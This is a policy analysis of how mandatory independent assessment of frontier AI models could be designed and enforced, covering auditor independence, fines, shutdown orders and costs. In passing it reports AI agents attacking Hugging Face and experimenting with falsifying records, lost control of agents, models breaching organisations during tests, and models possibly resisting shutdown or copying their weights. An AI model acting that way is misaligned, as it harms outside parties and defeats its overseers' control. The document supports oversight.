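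The old system is a useful comparison because letting the audited company pick and pay its auditor is standard in most industries, and Illinois has chosen it for frontier AI. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system made a disingenuously weak baseline, since everyone should expect assigned auditors to do better than ones the plants had picked. That is a fair reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere.

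Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, using software that prevents both the regulator and the auditors from choosing who audits whom. As of 2019, however, it had not introduced on-site rechecks. 3ie suggests that this could be due to a lack of money or staff and the influence of existing auditors. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but did not adopt it. A legislature that wants rechecks should probably write them into the law and fund them from the start.

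### What would carry over to frontier AI

Central payment would be the easiest arrangement to apply to AI, because a government would have much less trouble collecting money from a few very large companies than from hundreds of textile mills.

Random assignment would probably work less well for frontier AI than it did in Gujarat, which had around 40 audit firms, because only a few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. A draw among three candidates would add little randomness, and each of them would soon face the same developer again. Assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing a strict assessor. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better in complex settings, since an assessor needs time to learn a company's systems. A three-year term that the developer can't end early would be reasonable.

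Rechecking an AI model could be easier than rechecking a factory's emissions, which change from day to day, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model for a second team to test. That team could repeat a test of how often the model breaks into a simulated network and expect a similar result. It would have more trouble rechecking a judgement, such as whether a safety officer has real authority. Paying assessors for accuracy therefore makes sense only where a recheck gives a fairly clear answer. Paying them for each problem they find would bias them towards reporting too many.

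Having few assessors might encourage honesty by making each one's reputation more valuable. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle, but say recent American experience suggests that even very concentrated audit markets need a regulator.

### Enron, Boeing and PIP

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and collapsed too. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the case to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which should make other auditors careful. But the risk of ruin did not make Andersen careful enough. In 2002 Congress created a board that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It rejected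 mandatory rotation of auditors, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified for it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. AI assessors also need regular inspections, because a ruined reputation punishes them only after the damage is done.

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of regulators delegating too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees check aircraft on its behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Congressional investigators later found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about safety concerns and not passed them on. An AI regulator that relies on outside assessors would need enough experts of its own to notice what the assessors miss or leave out.

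Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. European manufacturers choose and pay a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has authorised to certify medical devices. PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved the company's quality system and announced its visits in advance, so staff could hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law has since made unannounced visits compulsory. An AI assessor could likewise ask, without warning, to test the version of a model that staff are using that day.

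### California's register of AI auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but it still lets developers choose and pay them. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, alongside the law on designating IVOs. Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency (statute text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

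The statute also gives the agency until that date to open the register. The State of California order that Newsom signed on September 18 moves this deadline to December 1, 2027. The order does not mention the ban on unregistered audits, so that ban still starts in 2029. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 for the register. December is correct, because the order's May deadline is for the IVO criteria.

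Registration is much less demanding than licensing. An auditor must list its certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. It does not have to pass an exam or show the state a sample of its work. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

The independence rules are more demanding, though they leave some gaps.

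| Subject | Rule in AB 1405 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Money and other ties | The auditor may have no interest or relationship likely to impair its independence; reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself | The developer can still choose the auditor and negotiate the fee |
| The auditor's own work | The auditor may not evaluate anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the developer | The auditor may sell the developer other services if they don't impair its independence |
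| Former employees | An auditor may not assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer in the past 12 months | The person may audit a different part of the company |
| Future employees | Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they work on its audit | They may take one as soon as they finish |

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient.

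Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, whether the developer followed its internal safety standards, and suggested remedies where appropriate. The auditor must also list anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. Requiring auditors to disclose these gaps is valuable because a developer can't withhold important data and still receive a report that looks complete. However, the auditor only has to give the report to the developer, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

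If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. The agency can also remove the auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Anyone can report misconduct online, and an auditor may not retaliate against employees who do. But the law does not require routine inspections or rechecks, so the agency will depend heavily on complaints, and neither the developer nor the auditor has much reason to complain about a lenient audit.

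The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplication and should encourage large accounting firms to enter the market. It also means that a board used to judging financial audits may have to decide whether an accountant assessed an AI laboratory properly.

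AB 1405 covers only audits of compliance with state law. An organisation that only tests what a model can do might therefore not have to register, although its findings could matter more than those of a compliance audit.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that running the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year. That fee might deter a small research group from registering, though it would matter little to a large accounting firm.

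### Thinner rules in Illinois and a study in Virginia

Illinois requires audits from 2028 but regulates the auditors less than California does. James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of an AI assurance company, write in The Korea Times that an auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer may not hire an auditor with whom it shares a financial interest. Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors.

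The competence rule is loose enough that, read literally, it might let an accounting firm qualify because it has worked with frontier safety experts, even if it employs none. The Malackowskis think accounting firms know how to audit a company's controls but still have to build technical expertise into their methods, while specialist AI evaluators have the expertise but don't normally do compliance audits.

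They also claim that the one arrangement Illinois forbids is the kind of research relationship many evaluators have with developers. This seems too strong, since they describe the law as forbidding a shared financial interest, and not every research relationship involves one. It is less clear whether free computing credits would count as a shared financial interest.

Virginia considered licensing assessors before requiring any audits. According to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), the original bill would have let organisations apply to a state technology agency for an IVO licence. Legislators turned the bill into a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directed the commission to examine the risks from AI, whether anyone can measure them, what existing standards require and what a framework for IVOs would cost. If the commission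 favoured such a framework, it had to consider whether licensing was feasible and which agency could run the licensing. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gave the commission $25,000 for the work. That may pay for a useful survey of other states' laws, but not for finding out whether assessors' tests work.

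### Four ways to choose and pay

Governments have four main options, and they can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer choice with rules | The developer | The developer | Quick to set up | Assessors compete to be lenient |
| State assignment | An official or a lottery | The developer, at a fixed fee | The developer can't reward leniency with more work | Officials may play favourites or pick an unsuitable assessor |
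| Levy-funded pool | The developer or the state | All covered developers, through a levy | The developer can't use fees to influence findings | The developer can still shop around if it chooses the assessor |
| Direct government testing | The government tests models itself | Taxpayers | The tester doesn't depend on developers for income | The government may underfund the tester or interfere with it |

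California's November report recommends licensing assessors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning assessors to developers. Choosing by lottery among licensed assessors with no conflicts of interest would make it harder for an official to send a hostile assessor to a company the governor dislikes. A developer could object for a stated reason, such as an assessor's financial ties to a rival, but could not keep rejecting candidates until it found one it liked.

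The report's proposed surcharge is less helpful. Developers would pay it on top of their auditors' fees, and the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, instead of to assessors. At a 10% rate, the surcharge would be $500,000 on a thorough $5 million audit and $50,000 on a superficial $500,000 one. If developers negotiated the fees, this would give them another reason to prefer the cheaper audit. A levy on each developer's AI spending would avoid this problem, because the levy would be the same however thorough the audit was.

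Letting developers choose their assessors is easiest to defend for narrow audits of whether a company followed its own procedures. Assessors can settle many of the questions from records, and a regulator can recheck a sample with little effort. There is much more to gain from leniency in tests that could block a release, so the state should probably assign those assessors and pay them from a pool.

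Neither assignment nor a pool would fully remove the soft pressure that Saurous described, because assessors also depend on developers for access. The law would have to guarantee that access too.

### Whether governments could do the testing

Governments could avoid the commercial conflict of interest by testing models themselves, but the main American tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is small and has become less independent. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's.

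Assuming each specialist costs $500,000 a year including overheads, CAISSI could afford 20 people if it spent nothing on computing, and the UK institute could afford 160. METR's inquiry into a single incident used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, so 25 similar inquiries would use up CAISSI's whole budget.

CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope that closer ties will bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for findings that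 nobody outside the government can see. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The UK institute has far more capacity, and some of its findings, such as those on models that cheat in tests, are public. But it is not fully independent of politicians or companies. It is part of a government department, so ministers control its budget and priorities, and it tests models with their developers' agreement.

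A public tester would be better protected if it had a director with a fixed term, funding for several years and a legal duty to publish what it safely can. It could also report to legislators instead of the president or a minister, as GAO does. Even a small public tester could be valuable if it rechecked a sample of private assessors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### How many assessors exist

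No official list of qualified assessors exists, so the best evidence is who has already done similar work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce have agreements for deep access at OpenAI, and Redwood Research took part in the Hugging Face investigation. With the two government institutes, this makes seven organisations. Allowing for others whose work is less public, a rough guess is that ten could examine a frontier model in depth today. Several of the ten already have relationships with developers that might disqualify them.

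One organisation can assess several developers. In the same study, METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report on all four. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. This arrangement uses scarce experts efficiently and lets them compare companies. But losing one assessor to a scandal or a conflict of interest could leave several developers without one.

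Suppose a mandate covers eight developers, and each one's yearly review takes eight specialists six months. The reviews would require the equivalent of 32 full-time specialists. If each developer also makes three major releases a year and each release takes four people two months to review, the total rises to 48. Rechecking a fifth of the work would raise the total to about 58. Keeping a permanent team of ten at each developer would instead take 80 people.

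The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, so dozens of suitable people exist. But sitting on a panel is a different commitment from testing models full time, and developers compete for the same people.

With steady funding and access, assessors could probably begin yearly reviews of a few developers within a year or two. Placing permanent teams at every developer would probably take longer. Audits of whether companies follow their own procedures could grow faster, because accounting firms can supply much of the labour. A legislature could start with in-depth reviews of the largest developers and cover more companies as assessors gain experience.

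## How would a mandatory condition be enforced?

Besides good assessors, a mandatory condition needs officials who know which companies it covers, can detect violations, and can impose penalties that outweigh what a company gained by breaking it. Today's frontier AI laws help officials detect violations, but in the United States they do very little to stop a developer willing to pay the fine.

### Finding out who is covered

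Most laws start from training compute because a very large training run is hard to hide. A leading AI chip from 2023 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days, and a project of that size shows up in chip orders, electricity bills and cloud contracts. But the same run stands out less as companies grow. A developer with 300,000 such chips could finish it in about ten days and describe it as one of its many experiments.

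California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, along with the compute for the original training run. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by stopping the original run early and finishing the model as a separate project. The law does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers and gets much of the larger model's ability with far less compute.

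SB 53 also leaves each developer to work out whether the law covers it, because it creates no register of covered developers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year and consider whether someone other than the developer could verify who meets them. Illinois will have a register, but companies must add themselves. Officials could compare such a list with cloud providers' records of their largest customers. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on computing providers, but CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers.

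Regulators can also define coverage by what a model can do. The EU can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. A proposed California ballot initiative would have a commission set a "Frontier Capability Threshold" using measurable criteria. This approach is somewhat circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires tests. A sensible combination would require developers of high-compute models to notify the regulator, then use an initial test to determine what they must do next.

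### Detecting evasion

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's limit is 72 hours, according to CSIS.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can also count, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report, although the agents' experiments with falsifying records make that debatable.

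California's November recommendations would require developers to report more incidents, and sooner. According to Wiblin, developers would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. CalMatters reports that the new deadline for critical incidents would be 48 hours. If a catastrophe were imminent, it would be 24 hours, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

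More reports also mean more work for the people who read them. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the emergency office would receive about eight a week, and most would probably be minor. According to the Carnegie Endowment, how incident information is sorted is one of the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

The bigger weakness is that the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. A developer that monitors its models badly discovers, and so reports, fewer incidents. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring duty, or it will reward developers for monitoring poorly.

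Employees can report some violations that might otherwise be missed, since it is hard to hide a training run or a skipped assessment from the people who work on the model. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered" employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

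A covered employee is only someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The November recommendations would extend the whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. This would be useful because a contractor at a data centre may be the first outsider to notice an undeclared training run.

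### Compelling access

SB 53 does not let officials inspect a model, enter a laboratory or send in an assessor. The Attorney General can demand information while investigating a company, but the company may be slow to hand it over. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, but OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

The EU has stronger enforcement powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the developer's main duties.

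The penalty for refusing an assessor should equal the penalty for releasing a dangerous model. If the first is $1 million and the second is $1 billion, a developer with something to hide will refuse the assessor. A condition for operating deals with this problem automatically, because a developer can't release a model that hasn't been assessed, just as it can't release one that has failed.

Inspectors would also need to know that they had seen everything. They could compare a company's list of training runs with its data centres' electricity use and its records of which chips were busy. If a quarter of the computing didn't match any declared project, they could ask what it was for. These checks would make it harder to hide a model, though they wouldn't show what a hidden model can do.

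### Powers and penalties in current law

Of the four jurisdictions below, only the EU has a frontier AI law that lets a regulator take a dangerous model off the market.

| Law | Maximum fine | Power over a dangerous model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 |
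| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation | None, though a large developer must register to operate | Registration from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

California's Attorney General can sue for a fine when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. If the Attorney General decides not to sue, no one else can seek the fine, including competitors and victims.

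Neither New York's act nor Illinois's audit duty had taken effect by early December 2026, so nobody could yet have violated them. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, but California's most prominent case against a frontier developer, its November suit against OpenAI, relies on much older kinds of law.

### Fines compared with the gain from an early release

A developer with a revenue run rate of $47 billion a year takes in about $129 million a day. The figures below assume that its revenue is the same every day, that its turnover last year was also $47 billion, and that a euro is worth $1.15.

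| Maximum fine | In dollars | Revenue it equals |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 34 minutes |
| SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| EU AI Act, fixed amount | $17 million | 3.2 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.41 billion | 11 days |

The EU's maximum fine is based on turnover in the previous financial year, which favours a fast-growing company. If this developer's turnover was only $20 billion last year, the maximum falls to $600 million, less than five days of its current revenue.

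Daily revenue overstates what the developer gains by releasing a model early, because its older models would have brought in most of that money anyway. If skipping an assessment gets the new model out three weeks sooner, the model raises revenue by 10%, and half of the extra revenue is profit, the developer gains about $135 million. A $1 million fine is less than 1% of that gain, even if the developer is certain to pay it.

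The EU's maximum fine of $1.41 billion would deter this developer if it saw at least a 10% chance of having to pay. The true gain could be smaller, since some customers would have bought the model three weeks later anyway. It could also be much larger if being first wins customers who stay for years.

American legislators could raise the maximum, or make each day of unlawful operation a separate violation. A daily fine of $1 million would still be too low here, because the developer makes about $6.4 million in extra profit each day. A fine tied to the company's revenue or to what it gained would be better. The California initiative would add criminal penalties, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Executives may take the risk of their own prosecution more seriously than a fine on the company.

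### An assessor refused three weeks before release

Cedar, an imaginary developer, plans to release a frontier model on June 22. On June 1, its assessor asks for a version without safety filters and for interviews with the engineers who trained the model. Cedar refuses both requests. It says the assessor's computers aren't secure enough to hold the model, which may be true.

If oversight is voluntary, Cedar can release the model on schedule. The assessor can complain publicly if its contract allows it. SB 53 might still give California some leverage, because a large developer has to follow its own framework. If Cedar's framework promises an outside test of the unfiltered model before every release, the state can seek up to $1 million for a breach. If the framework says only that Cedar will "consider" outside tests, there is probably no violation. Cedar's published report on the model must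 also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so an attentive reader may notice that something is missing.

If audits are optional, Cedar again releases on June 22, but it has no audit to show a court or an insurer. It could also look for a less demanding assessor.

An audit duty like Illinois's makes little difference in June because the audit is annual and isn't tied to any release. If the next report isn't due until January, Cedar may not have broken the law yet. If it is still refusing in January, after customers have been using the model for about seven months, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million.

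If oversight is a condition for operating, Cedar can't lawfully release the model on June 22 unless it lets the assessor in. The regulator only needs to prove that the assessment hasn't taken place, not that the model is dangerous. If the remaining tests take 18 days, Cedar can still meet its date by letting the assessor in by June 4. Each day of refusal after that delays the release by a day. The delay puts far more pressure on Cedar than the fines do, since in the earlier example a day's delay cost the developer $6.4 million in profit.

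If Cedar releases the model anyway, the regulator can ask a court to order its withdrawal, and executives who defy the court risk being held in contempt. If Cedar must also pass the assessment, giving the assessor access is not enough to meet the condition.

The condition also gives the assessor a lot of power over Cedar, which an unreasonable assessor could abuse by asking for more and more as the release date approaches. The law would have to give an official the job of settling access disputes within a few days. Here, the official could have the assessor work on Cedar's own computers, which would address the security concern and show whether it was Cedar's real reason for refusing.

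### The shutdown order proposed in California

Withholding clearance does nothing about a model that is already causing harm, so California's November recommendations include an emergency power to shut models down. California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown." CSIS found that the idea had since lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. The governor's advisers revived it after the incidents of summer 2026.

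The developer would have to act first. Al Bayan describes containment plans, drawn up with cloud providers, for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access to a model. Independent assessors would test the plans regularly. Wiblin adds that companies would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider taking over the shutdown controls.

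The state would step in when a company couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. UA.News reports that officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The exact standard in any bill will matter because officials with one alarming but unconfirmed report might have evidence that is credible but not compelling, and in an emergency they may not have time to collect more.

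An order would take effect immediately and stay in force during court review, unless the developer persuaded a judge to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

Suppose agents in a developer's laboratory start breaking into hospital networks, and the company says it needs the weekend to understand what is happening. Officials could order it to cut off the agents' internet access immediately, but they would have no reason to shut down its public chatbot if that runs separately. Misuse may call for an even narrower response. The State of California order that commissioned the recommendations mentions apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI. If one person is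 responsible, closing that person's account and alerting the police may be enough.

### Appeals

A mistaken shutdown order could cost the developer with $47 billion in annual revenue close to $390 million if its whole service stayed offline for three days before a judge heard the case. Its customers might lose more. Wiblin expects developers to challenge the shutdown power on due process grounds, arguing that the state would be taking something from them without a fair hearing. A guaranteed hearing within a day or two should make the power easier to defend.

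An appeal over an ordinary refusal of clearance can move more slowly, because the model isn't yet on the market. Judges will rarely be able to tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound, so they would need independent technical advisers and a way to examine confidential evidence. It would also help to limit their rulings to whether officials followed the published standard and had enough evidence, which judges can reasonably assess, so that they don't have to decide from scratch whether a model is safe.

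The burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is unclear. Officials who issue an emergency order are interrupting a lawful business, so it seems fair to make them justify it. For clearance before release, there is a stronger case for putting the burden on the developer, because the developer has most of the evidence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States can already act against AI developers under general law. In September 2025, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, threatened to do so over ChatGPT's effects on children. "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

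On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the attacks. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models, and of creating a public nuisance by endangering public safety and disrupting local organisations and services.

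According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* also reports an allegation that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security couldn't reliably contain them. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

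Bonta wants money and a court order that would make OpenAI develop and test its models safely. If he wins, the order could work much like a condition for operating, but it would apply to only one company, and a judge would decide what safe testing means. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted a million misled customers as a million violations, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though it might well count far fewer.

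This kind of suit has serious limits as a substitute for a safety law. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, the state sued in November, and a ruling could take years. The consumer protection claim depends on OpenAI having misled people, so it would be much weaker against a developer that openly admitted its safeguards were poor. An order against OpenAI also wouldn't bind Anthropic, which Bonta's office was examining too, according to TheWrap.

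### Weights that anyone can download

If a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, a shutdown order will stop the model on the developer's own website but not the copies other people have downloaded. According to Al Bayan, California's November report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

Officials can still reduce how widely people use the model. They can ask the main download sites to remove it and order cloud companies to stop running it for customers. The largest models need many expensive chips, so these steps could prevent much of the large-scale use. They would do little to stop a criminal group or foreign government with its own computers, and those may be the users who worry officials most.

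The penalty for publishing a model without clearance has to be large enough to deter a developer that might earn nothing from the release. A fine based on revenue means little to a small laboratory that gives its model away, so personal liability for the people who approve an unlawful release might work better. Thieves won't apply for clearance before sharing stolen weights, so the regulator's best chance of preventing such a release is to check the laboratory's security beforehand.

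### Developers in other countries

A government could enforce a mandatory condition against a foreign developer that wants customers in its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Wiblin says California's rules could also apply, with some limits, to companies that do business in the state. Officials could fine such a company or stop it from selling the model in their market.

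A condition on sales also limits what an American developer can gain by moving away. Wiblin argues that the leading companies couldn't move all their researchers out of California within a few months. They could do so over several years, but the condition would still apply wherever they trained their models, while a condition on training might not.

A foreign laboratory with no customers, staff or property in the country is much harder to regulate. If it publishes a model's weights, officials can act only against the local companies that host or use them. If it keeps a dangerous model for its own use, a national regulator has almost no leverage and would need help from the laboratory's own government.

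### Models that stay inside the company

When a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers to complain about it or outsiders who can test it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The law requires more detailed public reports only when a developer deploys a model to others.

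Enforcing a condition on internal use would rely on whistleblowers, computing records and assessors who work inside the company. Stopping an unreleased model should be politically easier than stopping a public one because no customers depend on it. Confirming that it has stopped is harder, because staff could keep using a slightly altered copy under another name. To detect this, an inspector would need to see which models the company's computers were running.

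### Services that people depend on

A mandatory condition may be hard to enforce against a model that millions of people use at work. Suppose an assessor finds that a model used by hospitals, banks and government offices can be tricked into attacking the networks it has access to. Officials would know that a shutdown would cause immediate and visible disruption, while the attack might never happen. They may put off the decision, especially if the company is a large employer or taxpayer.

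Smaller measures would be easier for the regulator to take. It could stop the developer from signing up new customers, remove the model's access to outside networks, or make the developer go back to the previous version. If the previous version doesn't have the same weakness, hospitals would lose some recent improvements but keep a working service. The law could require developers to keep an earlier, cleared version ready, and hospitals and other critical users to plan for an interruption.

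An assessor's finding doesn't help if officials ignore it. Legislators could set a deadline, perhaps seven days after an assessor reports a serious danger, for the regulator to either order a remedy or explain to a legislative committee why it has not. The deadline would force officials to make a decision, though they could still make the wrong one.

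## What would a mandate cost, and which government could impose it?

The companies covered by a frontier AI mandate would pay little in assessors' fees but could lose a lot of money to delays. Outside testing also creates security risks, and badly designed rules can favour large companies or stay in force after they stop being useful. In the United States, the cost also depends on whether companies face one federal rule or several state ones.

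### Fees and delay

Nobody has yet had to buy an audit under Illinois's law, so a compulsory frontier audit has no market price. Government budgets give some idea of scale. California estimated that running its scheme for AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years. That is about ten times the centre's current budget.

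The staffing estimate in the section on assessors was 58 specialists for eight developers. At $500,000 each, they would cost $29 million a year, or $3.6 million per developer. If computing and the developer's own staff time add three times that amount, the total is about $14.5 million per developer, or 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $47 billion a year. These inputs are guesses, but the total would have to be over 30 times higher to reach 1% of revenue.

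Delay costs much more than assessors' fees. In the earlier example of a release held up by an assessment, each day cost the developer $6.4 million in profit, so a 30-day review would cost about $190 million. If doubling the assessors' budget shortened the review by even one day, the developer would save money overall. A legislature that wants to keep costs down should therefore worry more about having enough assessors than about what they charge.

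A slow review also tempts people to go around it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that FedRAMP, which clears cloud services for federal agencies, struggled to keep up with applications, and that some agencies used services it had not cleared.

### When the test itself does damage

Outside testing can also harm uninvolved people. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later paused external cybersecurity evaluations, which suggests it saw outside testing as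 part of the problem.

Assessors who test dangerous abilities need security as good as the developer's. Before a test starts, someone other than the team that set it up should confirm that the model can't reach the internet. The assessor should also watch the model during the test and be able to stop it immediately.

Sending a model's weights to outside assessors also raises the risk of theft. If each organisation with a copy has a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, sending copies to five assessors raises the yearly chance of a theft from 1% to about 6%. Assessors can avoid most of this increase by testing the model on the developer's computers, but this works only if the developer can't watch the tests and train the model to pass them.

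### What other security rules have cost and achieved

In the RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compared US security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, and used the comparison to rate four ways of improving security at AI developers. The study is about protecting systems and data, not model safety, but both kinds of oversight need standards, assessors and penalties.

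| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | High | High | High |
| Standards for developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues found public data on security too limited to conclude which kind of regime works best, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

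The case studies give the ratings some support. American electricity companies had voluntary reliability standards for years, but some did not fully follow them. The industry's standards body asked Congress for the power to penalise those companies, and got it in 2005.

Legal duties achieved little when companies assessed their own compliance. US law requires health care organisations to protect patients' data, and for years the government mostly relied on those organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors also vouched for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found failures such as missing multifactor authentication. The Pentagon now requires many of them to have an independent assessment. These cases are good evidence that self-assessments are unreliable, though they don't show how much security improved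 once outsiders started checking.

Enforcement was also thinly staffed. The health data rules cover more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. A frontier AI regulator would have a much easier job because it might oversee only a dozen companies.

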